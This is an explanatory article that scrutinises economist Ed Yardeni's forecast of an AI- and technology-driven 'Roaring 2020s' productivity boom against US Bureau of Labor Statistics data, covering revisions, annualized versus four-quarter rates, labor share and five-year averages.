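# The productivity data behind Ed Yardeni's forecast of an AI-driven boom

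## What the productivity figures measure and what Yardeni forecasts

Ed Yardeni is an American economist and the president of Yardeni Research, a firm that sells economic and market analysis to investors. He previously worked as an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the US Treasury, and as a chief strategist on Wall Street, according to The Reformed Broker's *The Roaring 2020's* (2020). Since August 2020, he has forecast that fast labor productivity growth will make this decade the "Roaring 2020s", a counterpart to the boom of the 1920s.

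Labor productivity is real output divided by hours worked. An economy can grow because people work more hours or because they produce more per hour, and Yardeni expects most of this decade's growth to come from higher output per hour. Artificial intelligence was a small part of his argument at first and is a much larger part now.

### How AI entered the forecast

Yardeni made the forecast on August 11, 2020, five months into the COVID-19 pandemic and more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. In Yardeni Research's *Another Roaring Twenties May Still Be Ahead* (2020), a briefing for clients, he recalled that a world war and the 1918 influenza had come just before the prosperity of the 1920s. He credited that boom to electricity, plumbing, the Model T and the assembly line, and he expected "technology-enhanced productivity" to drive the next one. For the 2020s he listed biotechnology,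 robotics and automation, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, 3D manufacturing, electric vehicles, batteries, blockchain and quantum computing. As evidence, he cited spending on information technology and research, which had reached a record 50.1 percent of all capital spending. That figure measured only what firms were buying, and it was still uncertain whether the purchases would raise output per hour.

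Two weeks later, Yardeni Research's *The Future Is Coming* (2020) covered the technologies Yardeni thought were closest to producing results: remote work, telemedicine, faster wireless networks, robots and 3D printers, and better batteries. AI had no entry of its own, but it came up in the list repeated from the first briefing and in a quoted remark about driverless cars.

Neither briefing based the case on a worker shortage. Yardeni was making that argument by 2021, when, according to Business Insider, he told CNBC that labor-force growth had "slowed dramatically" and was putting companies under pressure. In Yardeni QuickTakes' *DEEP DIVE* (2024), a February article in his firm's newsletter, he based the whole scenario on "chronic labor shortages, especially of skilled workers". Firms that cannot hire enough people have a reason to get more from the workers they have, and technology helps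 them do so. This reasoning applies to any labor-saving technology, not only AI. In the same article, Yardeni suggested that the boom might have begun at the end of 2015 and resumed after the pandemic, which would put its start well before generative AI.

By January 2024, AI had moved to the top of Yardeni's list of technologies. Fortune (2024) summarized his view that month as a productivity boom from "new technologies like AI and robotics", with labor scarcity still as the basic premise. In 2026, his argument also includes corporate spending on AI. Yardeni (2026), in *Irrational Exuberance In S&P 500 FEMO?*, credited the AI investment boom with extraordinary demand and profit margins in the semiconductor industry. Such spending raises orders and earnings immediately, even if the chips never make workers more productive.

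His productivity argument itself still does not require AI. In the public excerpt of his January 2026 briefing on productivity, he never mentions AI and attributes the 2025 jump in productivity to strong output and nearly flat hours. In *2028 Should Be A Good Year*, Yardeni (2026) restated the original thesis as one about "rapidly proliferating technologies" and did not single any out. The forecast could therefore come true with AI as a minor cause, and economists dispute how much AI has contributed so far.

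### Targets and odds

Yardeni's numbers have come down over time. In 2021 he told Barron's that productivity growth could double from 2 to 4 percent by 2025 and stay there, according to Validea's *Here's Why a Long-Time Bull Thinks Stock Prices Will Keep Rising*. In Yardeni QuickTakes' January 2026 *DEEP DIVE* on 2025, he asked readers to assume that growth had risen from 2.0 to 3.0 percent that year and would remain there "for the foreseeable future". Official figures published since then put productivity growth for 2025 as a whole at 2.1 percent.

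In the same article, Yardeni expects real GDP to grow by 3.5 to 4.0 percent a year if productivity growth keeps improving. Members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee put longer-run growth at 1.8 percent on average, and he thinks they underestimate productivity.

Yardeni gave the Roaring 2020s scenario a "subjective probability" of 60 percent in January 2026. He split the remaining 40 percent evenly between a stock market surge followed by a collapse, and a bad outcome for both the economy and the market before 2030. In October 2026 he lowered the odds of the Roaring 2020s from 80 to 70 percent and raised those of the bearish case from 20 to 30 percent, so he must have raised the Roaring 2020s odds after January. The October figures come from Financial Independence Hub's *Ed Yardeni’s market outlook* (2026), a recap by the fund company that hosted him for a talk in Toronto.

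These odds are a poor guide to his confidence in the productivity data, because the 70 percent applies to the whole scenario. That scenario also includes a decade that ends without a recession and with the S&P 500 stock index at 10,000. The main risk he named in October was rising bond yields, so he could have cut the odds without changing his mind about productivity.

### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics builds the series

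The figures Yardeni cites come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). They cover the nonfarm business sector, which produced about 76 percent of nominal GDP in 2025. The BLS describes its method in the technical notes to *Productivity and Costs*, its quarterly release of September 2026.

To measure output, the agency subtracts the output of general government, nonprofit institutions, farms and households from GDP. The household part includes the housing that owner-occupiers in effect provide to themselves. Statisticians value much government and nonprofit output by what it costs to produce, which would limit how much its measured productivity could change.

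The BLS estimates the hours people actually worked mainly from the monthly payroll survey, in which employers report the number of jobs they have and the hours they pay for. Paid hours include holidays and sick days, so the BLS uses a separate survey of employers to subtract paid leave. It then uses a survey of households to add off-the-clock work and the hours of the self-employed and unpaid family workers.

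The agency converts output and hours worked into indexes, with 2017 set to 100, and divides the output index by the hours index to measure productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, the output index was 127.1 and the hours index was 105.9. The resulting productivity index was 120.0, meaning an hour of work produced 20 percent more than it had in 2017.

The BLS calculates the productivity series, though Yardeni's January 2026 article credits it to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the Commerce Department agency that compiles GDP. The BEA supplies the output data and most of the pay data behind the labor cost figures, while the BLS estimates the hours. Yardeni also described hours as total nonfarm business payroll employment multiplied by the average private-sector workweek, which leaves out the self-employed, whom the official series includes.

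Both output and hours are revised after publication. The BEA revises GDP as fuller data on spending and income arrive. The payroll survey is a sample, and once a year the BLS adjusts it to match near-complete job counts from unemployment insurance records. Small revisions to either can matter because productivity growth is the difference between output growth and hours growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) release of January 2026 put productivity growth at 4.9 percent for the third quarter of 2025, with output up 5.4 percent and hours up 0.5 percent. Later data cut hours growth to 0.2 percent and left output growth unchanged, which raised productivity growth to 5.2 percent. For the fourth quarter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) first published productivity growth of 2.8 percent, with output up 2.6 percent. By September 2026, later revisions had lowered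 output growth to 1.3 percent and productivity growth to 1.6 percent.

### Quarterly rates and four-quarter rates

The growth rates just quoted are annualized, meaning they show how much productivity would rise in a year if it kept growing at a single quarter's pace. The index rose from 117.4 in the second quarter of 2025 to 118.9 in the third, an increase of about 1.28 percent. Compounded over four quarters (1.0128⁴), that is 5.2 percent.

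A four-quarter rate compares the same 118.9 with the index a year earlier, 116.0, which gives an increase of 2.5 percent. This rate is not extrapolated, and the period includes the first quarter of 2025, when productivity fell.

Annualizing one quarter's growth multiplies it, along with any measurement error, roughly fourfold. Yardeni called the 4.9 percent first reported for the third quarter of 2025, along with the 4.1 percent for the quarter before it, "awesome numbers". The same January release put growth over four quarters at 1.9 percent, slightly below the 2.0 percent he was treating as the old, slower pace. The latest data show a similar gap. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports annualized growth of 3.6 percent, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts growth over four quarters at 2.1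 percent.

### Capital deepening and total factor productivity

According to the BLS, output per hour can rise because of changes in technology, capital investment, how fully firms use their capacity, how production is organized, managerial skill and workers' effort, among other causes.

*Capital deepening* is an increase in the capital available per hour worked, such as more machines, software or buildings for the same labor. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is output relative to labor and capital inputs combined. It rises when the same workers with the same equipment produce more. Leaving aside changes in the skill mix of the workforce, the relation is:

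growth in labor productivity ≈ (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + growth in TFP

If capital earns 40 percent of income and capital per hour grows by 2.5 percent, labor productivity rises by 1 percent even if TFP does not change.

Yardeni assumes an acceleration of that same one point, and its source matters for a forecast tied to AI. A company that fills a building with servers adds to capital per hour, while an insurer whose staff settle more claims a day with the computers they already have adds to TFP. The BLS labor productivity series does not separate the two.

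### What one more point of productivity growth would do

Yardeni argues from productivity to GDP and inflation by way of two accounting identities. Because productivity is output divided by hours,

output growth ≈ hours growth + productivity growth.

In the third quarter of 2025, hours growth of 0.2 percent and productivity growth of 5.2 percent gave output growth of 5.4 percent. Unit labor costs, the labor cost of one unit of output, equal hourly compensation divided by productivity, and therefore

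unit labor cost growth ≈ hourly pay growth − productivity growth.

In the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose at a 2.6 percent rate and productivity at 1.4 percent, so unit labor costs rose 1.2 percent.

Growth in unit labor costs equals pay growth minus productivity growth, so raising productivity growth from 2.0 to 3.0 percent lowers it by one percentage point if pay growth stays the same. Yardeni expects lower inflation, higher real wages and wider profit margins to follow. These gains must share that one point. Real wage growth rises by as much as inflation falls, and only the remainder goes to margins.

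Recent data fit poorly with Yardeni's claim to the Toronto audience that wages rise faster than prices "when productivity is moving". Over the four quarters to mid-2026, productivity rose 2.2 percent and unit labor costs rose only 1.4 percent, yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that real hourly pay fell 0.1 percent. Pay rose 3.7 percent before inflation, which implies that consumer prices rose about 3.8 percent. In January Yardeni had expected inflation to fall to 2.0 percent during the year. Labor's share of output was the lowest since the series began in 1947.

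Yardeni says the extra point of productivity growth would add "a full percentage point per year" to GDP growth. The arithmetic is correct if hours worked grow as fast as they would have otherwise. The rates below are illustrative.

| Case | Productivity growth | Hours growth | Output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 2.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Productivity speeds up, hours unaffected | 3.0% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
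| Productivity speeds up, hours slow by a point | 3.0% | −0.5% | 2.5% |

If firms use a productivity gain to make the same output with less labor, GDP growth does not change. Yardeni expects firms to become more productive because they cannot find workers, which would make some slowing in the growth of hours worked likely. In January he acknowledged part of this problem, listing the risk that real wages might not rise fast enough to offset weak employment.

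In 2024 Yardeni wrote that potential GDP growth equals labor force growth plus productivity growth, which over the five years to the end of 2023 came to 0.6 plus 1.5, or 2.1 percent. This simpler version of the identity uses the labor force instead of hours worked, but the labor force includes people without jobs and doesn't account for how long anyone works. The labor force grew 1.8 percent in 2025 by his figures, while nonfarm business hours grew 0.4 percent.

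The productivity series covers nonfarm business, about three quarters of the economy, so an extra percentage point of output growth there directly adds roughly 0.76 of a point to GDP growth. For GDP growth to rise by a full point, output from government, nonprofits, households and farms would also have to grow faster.

Even on the generous assumption that GDP grows as fast as nonfarm output, with productivity growing by 3.0 percent a year, hours worked would have to grow by 0.5 to 1.0 percent for GDP growth to reach Yardeni's range of 3.5 to 4.0 percent. Hours have grown by 0.4 percent a year since the end of 2019 and by 0.2 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026. Hiring has not picked up since then. *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) recorded 6,000 fewer payroll jobs in November than in October.

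## The upturn since 2022 in the official figures

US labor productivity grew at an annualized rate of 20.9 percent in the second quarter of 2020, the fastest in a series that goes back to 1947, according to Trading Economics, a data provider. Output fell sharply as the pandemic closed businesses, but hours worked fell even faster. Many of the lost hours were in restaurants, hotels and shops, where output per hour is low, so average output per hour rose.

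Productivity then fell as firms rehired, at a rate of 5.9 percent in the first quarter of 2022 and 4.1 percent in the second, according to estimates from the time in Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Revised Slightly Higher in Q3* (2022). By that autumn, it had been lower than a year earlier for three quarters in a row, for the first time since 1982. Growth returned in 2023.

The table shows annual growth in the nonfarm business sector. The rows for 2021 to 2023 come from the March 2026 release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the other two from its September 2026 release.

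| Year | Productivity | Output | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.1% | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| 2022 | −1.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 2.9% | −0.1% |
| 2025 | 2.1% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

Output growth stayed between 2.5 and 3.1 percent after 2021, while hours growth fell from 4.0 percent to slightly below zero. Productivity growth rose by 4.5 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, and slower growth in hours accounts for about 4.1 of those points. Output grew at the same rate in 2025 as in 2022, when productivity was falling.

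The strength of the upturn depends on the starting date. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* put growth since the start of 2023 at 2.7 percent a year, well above trend. In the September 2026 data, the rate from the same start through the middle of 2026 is about 2.6 percent. Both figures include the recovery but leave out the fall before it. From 2021 to 2025, growth averaged only 1.4 percent a year.

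The BLS measures the current business cycle from the last peak, in the fourth quarter of 2019. From then to the second quarter of 2026, productivity grew 2.1 percent a year, up from 1.5 percent in the previous cycle, which ran from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019. Growth in that previous cycle was unusually slow, and the current rate only matches the average since 1947. The current cycle has not ended, so its average could still change.

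Manufacturing has contributed little to the upturn. Its productivity has grown 0.5 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with an average of 2.1 percent since 1987, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This is a poor result for Yardeni's forecast, which listed robotics, automation and 3D manufacturing among the drivers of the boom.

Nonfinancial corporations, which produce about half of GDP, have done better, with productivity growth of 2.8 percent in 2024 and 2.9 percent in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates their output from the costs and incomes of production, so their figures are a partial check on the main series. The check is not very firm, because in January 2026 the BLS cut its estimate of their 2024 productivity growth from 4.3 to 2.6 percent.

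### The quarters since the start of 2025

The quarterly figures below are annualized, except in the last column. The figures through the second quarter of 2026 are from the September release. The last row is from the November 5 release, as reported in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Productivity | Output | Hours worked | Productivity over four quarters |
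|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | −0.9% | −0.9% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| 2025 Q2 | 4.2% | 5.2% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 2025 Q3 | 5.2% | 5.4% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 2025 Q4 | 1.6% | 1.3% | −0.2% | 2.5% |
| 2026 Q1 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| 2026 Q2 | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 2026 Q3 | 3.6% | 3.7% | 0.1% | 2.1% |

In November the BLS also revised productivity growth for the second quarter of 2026 up from 1.4 to 2.1 percent, because output had been stronger than it first estimated. It put growth over the current cycle at 2.2 percent a year.

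The four-quarter rate has stayed between 2.0 and 2.9 percent since the start of 2025. It was higher in the first half of 2024, at 3.3 and then 3.2 percent. Yardeni assumes a step up to 3.0 percent in 2025, but the rate was 3.0 percent for 2024 and lower in 2025.

The case for a revival looked stronger last spring. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026*, a review from a British research organization, put trend productivity growth in nonfarm business at 2.5 percent in the first quarter, the highest since the revival of 1997 to 2005. The four-quarter rate then fell from 2.9 to 2.2 percent in a single quarter, partly because the four-quarter period no longer included the strong second quarter of 2025.

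The productivity growth figure of 3.6 percent for the third quarter of 2026 is likely to be revised up. The BLS calculated it when the official estimate of GDP growth for that quarter was 3.4 percent. On November 25 the government raised that estimate to 4.3 percent, mainly because of business investment in AI and software and stronger consumer spending (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Axios). If the estimate of nonfarm output growth rises by the same 0.9 points and the estimate of hours doesn't change, productivity growth would be about 4.5 percent for the quarter and 2.3 percent over four quarters.

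### Yardeni's forecast for the fourth quarter of 2025

The two quarters of strong productivity growth in 2025 that impressed Yardeni in January 2026 remain strong after revision, and the BLS now puts growth in both slightly higher than he did. But they came between a quarter in which productivity fell and one in which it grew by less than its long-run average. Yardeni also put output growth over the year to the third quarter at 3.4 percent, while the BLS figure at the time was 2.8 percent.

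In the same Yardeni QuickTakes article, he wrote that productivity "probably continued to grow rapidly" in the fourth quarter. He relied on GDPNow, a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta model that updates its estimate of current GDP growth as monthly data arrive. The estimate had risen to 5.4 percent after a trade report showed a large drop in imports and a jump in exports in October, then fell to 5.1 percent after the next day's employment report. Hours worked were barely growing, so output growth near 5 percent would have meant productivity growth near 5 percent as well.

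The BLS has published at least three estimates for that quarter. The text of the second appears in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*.

| Published | Productivity | Output | Hours worked | Unit labor costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 5, 2026 | 2.8% | 2.6% | −0.2% | 2.8% |
| March 24, 2026 | 1.8% | 1.5% | −0.2% | 4.4% |
| September 3, 2026 | 1.6% | 1.3% | −0.2% | 2.1% |

Yardeni was right about hours but wrong about output. GDP grew at a rate of 0.2 percent in that quarter, according to the latest official data, which Brown charts. The federal government shutdown that autumn probably explains part of the difference between GDP and nonfarm output, because it reduced government output and the productivity series excludes general government. One bad quarter does little to weaken a forecast for a decade, but it shows how much of the "roaring" productivity of early 2026 depended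 on a GDP estimate that one month of trade data could change sharply.

### How the March 2026 revision changed hours

Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, nonfarm output rose 6.0 percent and hours worked rose 0.7 percent. Hours did not yet appear that flat when Yardeni wrote in January, because the BLS then estimated that they had grown 0.9 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2025.

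With its annual payroll adjustment in March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 but did not change output. In the September data, hours grew 0.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2025, output growth is still 2.8 percent, and productivity growth is 2.5 percent instead of 1.9 percent. The estimate of productivity growth for 2024 rose from 2.8 to 3.0 percent.

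The agency revised productivity up because employers had used fewer hours than it first estimated, not because output was higher. The revision helped Yardeni's case, since productivity had grown faster over the year than the official figures showed when he wrote.

### Why hours have been flat

Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, reads the gap between output and hours as a sign of an emerging structural shift. The Lab suggests that the gap reflects efficiency gains, better allocation of existing workers, early effects of AI, or some mix of these. It also argues that firms are not pushing their staff to work longer hours. Staff may still be working more intensely within the same hours, which would also raise measured productivity. Such gains tend to fade when firms start hiring again, while gains from better methods and equipment should last as hours recover.

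Another possibility is that employers have become reluctant to hire, whether or not they have found better ways of working. That would tend to raise unemployment, reduce job openings and slow pay growth. Recent data mostly show the opposite. Job openings rose from 7.19 million in August 2026 to 7.52 million in September, Times of Oman reported, and layoffs were little changed at 1.6 million. Unemployment fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent in November even though payrolls shrank slightly.

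Yardeni blames the labor market's problem on a shortage of workers. In *Economic Week Ahead* (Yardeni 2026), he and his colleague Toby Hearst described the problem as "supply, not demand" and noted that unemployment had fallen because the labor force shrank. He has made the same argument since at least 2021, and restrictions on immigration would strengthen it.

A shortage of workers fits 2025 less easily, though it is more plausible than Yardeni's own figures suggested. In January he found it "interesting" that employment had been weak even though the labor force had grown 1.8 percent, with the foreign-born labor force growing just as fast. But much of that growth came from a BLS update to its population estimates in January 2025. The update added about two million people to the labor force in one month, and the BLS did not revise the earlier months to match. Without that addition, the labor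 force grew by roughly half a percent over the year.

Pay growth only modestly supports the shortage argument. If employers were competing hard for scarce workers, hourly pay growth should be accelerating. The November figures for productivity and unit labor costs imply that hourly pay rose about 4.5 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hardly more than the 4.3 percent for 2025 in the September data.

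Lower immigration can also raise measured productivity without making any worker more productive. If the missing workers would mostly have taken jobs with low output per hour, their absence raises the average, as the layoffs of 2020 did. Data on hours by industry would help show whether this is happening, because a shortage of immigrant labor should reduce hours in construction, hotels and food processing, while a general gain in efficiency should raise output per hour within many industries at once.

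The investment boom may also explain the upturn. Producing software and computing equipment can add a lot of output per hour of labor, so a surge in spending on them can raise total output with little hiring. Productivity growth would then be concentrated in a few industries and would weaken if the spending stopped. The reasons for the November upgrade to GDP are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, because AI investment could also be booming while firms throughout the economy were becoming more efficient.

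These explanations can all be partly true, and the national totals cannot show how much each contributes or how sectors differ. In manufacturing, hours grew at a rate of 2.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.0 percent in the third, while hours across nonfarm business barely changed.

### Unit labor costs and inflation

In January 2026 Yardeni supported his reading of the productivity data with figures on labor costs. Unit labor costs had fallen at a rate of 1.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and had risen only 1.2 percent over the year. He took this as confirmation of his forecast of 2.0 percent inflation.

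Revisions have since eliminated the quarterly fall in unit labor costs. The official estimate of hourly pay growth in that quarter was raised from 2.9 to 6.2 percent, and the BLS now estimates that unit labor costs rose at a rate of 1.0 percent. Trading Economics' *US Labor Costs Fall Unexpectedly in Q3* already included the new figure in March. The broader claim has held up better. Unit labor costs rose 5.2 percent in 2022, 2.2 percent in 2025 and 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The latest rate is moderate and would be compatible with inflation of about 2 percent.

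Inflation has nevertheless stayed high. Yardeni's December preview puts consumer price inflation at 3.7 percent over the year to October and forecasts about the same for November. Energy is one reason. McBride (2026) reports in *Economic Weekly December 4, 2026* that gasoline cost 18 percent more in early December than at the end of February. Excluding food and energy, prices rose 2.6 percent over the year to October by the consumer price index and 3.3 percent by the Federal Reserve's preferred measure.

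The September productivity release contains another part of the explanation. The price of a unit of nonfarm output covers labor costs and everything else: profits, interest, depreciation, rent and taxes on production. Over the four quarters to mid-2026, labor costs per unit rose 1.4 percent and these nonlabor payments rose 9.2 percent. With labor taking about 53 percent of output, the price should have risen by about

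(0.53 × 1.4) + (0.47 × 9.2) ≈ 5.1 percent,

and the published increase was 5.0 percent. Nearly all of it came from the nonlabor side. Among nonfinancial corporations, profits per unit of output rose 17.8 percent. Low unit labor costs make low inflation possible, but firms can also keep the difference, and in that year they seem to have kept much of it.

### Real pay and labor's share

Yardeni says productivity drives real hourly compensation, which is pay and benefits per hour after inflation. The annual figures are consistent with this. Productivity grew 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.1 percent in 2025, while real hourly compensation grew 2.5 percent and then 1.6 percent.

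The 0.1 percent fall in real hourly pay over the year to mid-2026 came from the September release. In November the BLS reported that real pay had risen 1.0 percent over the year to the third quarter, about half as much as productivity, which rose 2.1 percent. One better quarter cannot explain the difference. Real pay grew at a rate of 1.1 percent in the third quarter, and combining this with the September figures for the previous three quarters gives a fall of about 0.6 percent over the year. The BLS must have raised its estimates of pay in those earlier quarters considerably, so the 0.1 percent fall probably no longer stands.

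Over a longer period the gap is large. In the September data, productivity in the second quarter of 2026 was 20.0 percent above its 2017 level and real hourly pay was 9.2 percent above. An identity shows where the rest went:

real hourly pay = productivity × (unit labor costs ÷ output prices) × (output prices ÷ consumer prices)

With each term measured relative to 2017, this gives 1.092 ≈ 1.200 × 0.934 × 0.974. The middle term is the labor share, the part of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Its decline accounts for about 70 percent of the gap. The last term is below one because the prices workers pay rose faster than the prices of what they produce.

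That share was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, a record low. In the Commerce Department's separate measure for the whole economy, pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the same quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which they made up less than half. The two shares differ partly because the BLS adds an estimate of what the self-employed earn for their labor.

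A falling labor share is good for profit margins, which Yardeni also expected to widen. It is harder to reconcile with his account of the labor market, because workers in short supply can normally claim at least their usual share of what they produce.

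## The five-year average and Yardeni's productivity cycles

Yardeni judges the trend in productivity by its growth over the latest 20 quarters, expressed as an annual rate. If P is the productivity index, the formula is

five-year average = 100 × [(P now ÷ P 20 quarters earlier)^(1/5) − 1].

If the index rises from 100 to 110 in five years, it grows an average of 1.9 percent a year, whether it climbed steadily or jumped to 115 and fell back. This is because growth over the whole period is the product of 20 quarterly ratios, (P₁ ÷ P₀) × (P₂ ÷ P₁) × … × (P₂₀ ÷ P₁₉), and every value except the first and the last cancels out.

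The long span removes most of the quarterly noise. An error of 1 percent in the latest index changes an annualized quarterly rate by about 4 percentage points, but it changes the five-year average by only 0.2. A distortion in the starting quarter matters just as much as one in the latest quarter, though, and it shows up five years after the event. From one quarter to the next,

change in the average ≈ (growth in the new quarter − growth in the quarter that drops out) ÷ 20,

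with both growth rates annualized. The average can therefore rise because productivity is doing well now or because it did badly five years ago.

Yardeni sometimes uses a smoother version. In February 2024, Yardeni QuickTakes tracked the yearly change in a five-year moving average. Over a year, this average adds four new quarters and drops four old ones, so the result depends on two full years instead of two single quarters. This helps explain why he reported only 1.5 percent for the end of 2023, when his standard measure was 1.8 percent a quarter earlier.

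### The cycles in Yardeni's chart

The 1.8 percent reading for the third quarter of 2023 comes from "Productivity Cycles", a set of charts by Yardeni, Johnson and Quintana (2023) in *US Economic Indicators*. The main chart plots the five-year average since 1952. The average was high in the mid-1960s, fell during the inflation of the 1970s and was below 1 percent in the early 1980s. It reached another high in the early 2000s and was below 1 percent again by the mid-2010s. Yardeni (2021), in *Can Washington Raise Wages?*, put the earlier peaks at around 4 percent.

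In that 2021 article, he wrote that productivity growth had been accelerating since about 2015. By November 2023, he was calling this a boom. According to Yardeni QuickTakes, the boom had begun in early 2016, the pandemic had interrupted it, and the pandemic's aftereffects would probably speed it up. Productivity had just grown at an annualized rate of 4.7 percent in one quarter.

The index partly supports this dating. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it averaged 100 in 2017 and reached 121.9 in the third quarter of 2026, a growth rate of about 2.2 percent a year. Growth since the end of 2019 has also been 2.2 percent a year, so it must have been close to that between 2017 and the pandemic. After the pandemic's jump and reversal, the index was back near its earlier path. Growth of 2.2 percent is faster than in the previous cycle, and Yardeni saw the improvement early, but it only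 matches the postwar average, so "boom" is a generous word for it.

The charts also show that in late 2023 the five-year average was 1.7 percent for nonfinancial corporations and −0.5 percent for manufacturing. Corporate productivity later seemed to be growing faster than that of the wider nonfarm sector, but in November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of corporate productivity growth for 2025 from 2.9 to 2.1 percent and raised the nonfarm figure to 2.3 percent.

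Yardeni sees a matching cycle in real pay. He argued in 2021 that its five-year growth had tracked productivity "very closely" since 1952. He preferred to adjust pay for the price of nonfarm output, but found the same match using the Federal Reserve's preferred measure of consumer prices. He expected real pay growth to reach about 4 percent too. Real pay has since grown more slowly than productivity, even by his preferred measure. Yardeni and colleagues showed real pay growing 1.4 percent a year in late 2023, against 1.8 percent for productivity. Between 2017 and the third quarter of 2026, real pay measured his way rose about 14 percent and productivity 22 percent, a gap that reflects labor's falling share of output.

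### The target of 3 to 4 percent

In 2021 Yardeni expected the five-year average to rise to between 3 and 4 percent by the middle of the decade. By November 2023 he had pushed that date back about five years, and expected a peak of around 4 percent by the end of the decade.

Calculating the latest reading requires an index value for the third quarter of 2021. The tables in the November 2026 release begin in 2024, when the index averaged 115.8. Working back with annual growth of 3.2 percent in 2024, 2.0 percent in 2023 and −1.5 percent in 2022 gives an average of about 111.7 for 2021. Productivity fell in the third quarter of that year, so the value for that quarter was probably about 111. The five-year average is then

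100 × [(121.9 ÷ 111)^(1/5) − 1] ≈ 1.9 percent.

An error of half a point in the estimate for 2021 would change the result by about 0.1.

The same method gives about 1.6 percent for the end of 2025, roughly half the bottom of Yardeni's range. The index stood at 119.8 then, and an average of 3 percent would have required about 128. The comparison is partly unfair to him, because the five-year period started in late 2020, when the pandemic had pushed up measured productivity. But even measured from the end of 2019, growth to the end of 2025 was only about 2.2 percent a year.

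Productivity has grown about 2.6 percent a year since late 2023, but the five-year average has barely moved because productivity grew about as fast in the quarters that dropped out of it. Those quarters ran from late 2018 to the third quarter of 2021 and included the jump of 2020. The comparison is not exact, because in early 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its estimates of hours and productivity for 2018 to 2023.

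### Why the average will probably rise in 2027

A *base effect* is a change in a growth rate caused by the starting point of the comparison rather than by current growth. The five-year average is about to have a large one, because the steep falls in productivity in the first half of 2022 will soon drop out of the five-year window.

The table assumes that productivity grows at a steady 2 percent after the third quarter of 2026, slightly below its postwar average. The growth rates that drop out of the five-year average are estimates from the time, taken from an August 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics release for 2021 and from Haver Analytics for 2022.

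| Quarter | Growth added | Growth dropped | Five-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 Q3 (actual) | 3.6% | −3.9% | 1.9% |
| 2026 Q4 | 2.0% | 6.3% | 1.7% |
| 2027 Q1 | 2.0% | −5.9% | 2.1% |
| 2027 Q2 | 2.0% | −4.1% | 2.4% |
| 2027 Q3 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The average first dips because the strong final quarter of 2021 drops out. It then rises by about 0.8 points in three quarters, even though current growth has not changed. On Yardeni's chart, this rise would look like the upswing he has been predicting. If growth stayed at 2 percent, the average would fall back to about 2.1 percent by the end of 2029.

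Later revisions may have changed the size of the falls in 2022. The August 2022 release put the first-quarter fall at 7.4 percent, and by December the estimate was 5.9 percent. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its exact size, because productivity for 2022 as a whole still shows a decline.

Shorter averages are even more sensitive to their starting points. Ernie Tedeschi, a former chief economist of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, pointed to a rise in the three-year average of productivity growth from 0.4 percent in the third quarter of 2023 to 2.8 percent at the end of 2025. Traders Union's *Ernie Tedeschi* reports his figures and describes the change as a meaningful positive shift. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because the earlier period began in the third quarter of 2020, when productivity was unusually high just after the pandemic jump, and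 the later one began in the fourth quarter of 2022, when it was unusually low just after the fall.

Productivity grew only about 1.4 percent a year from the third quarter of 2020 to the end of 2025, but that figure is too pessimistic because the starting point was inflated. The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* shows how much the starting point matters. Growth to the third quarter of 2025 was 1.3 percent a year when measured from the first quarter of 2021, but 2.0 percent when measured from the end of 2019. The end of 2019 is the better starting point because it comes before both the jump and the fall.

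Revisions have also weakened Tedeschi's second piece of evidence, that productivity growth had picked up during 2025. He compared growth of 2.3 percent over the four quarters of 2024 with 2.8 percent over the four quarters of 2025, the figure the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in March 2026. The latest estimates are 2.6 percent for 2024 and 2.4 percent for 2025.

### What the forecast now needs

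An average for the five years to the end of 2029 starts in the fourth quarter of 2024, when the index was 117.0. For the average to reach 3 percent, the index must rise to 117.0 × 1.03⁵, or about 135.6. It is now 121.9, with 13 quarters to go, so the growth required is

100 × [(135.6 ÷ 121.9)^(1/3.25) − 1] ≈ 3.3 percent a year.

The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates.

| Annual growth from 2026 Q3 to 2029 Q4 | Five-year average at the end of 2029 |
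|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 3.0% | 2.8% |
| 3.3% | 3.0% |
| 4.9% | 4.0% |

Productivity has grown about 2.4 percent a year since the end of 2024. Even if it grew in the remaining quarters at the 3.0 percent pace that Yardeni asked readers to assume in January 2026, the five-year average would be a little short of 3 percent.

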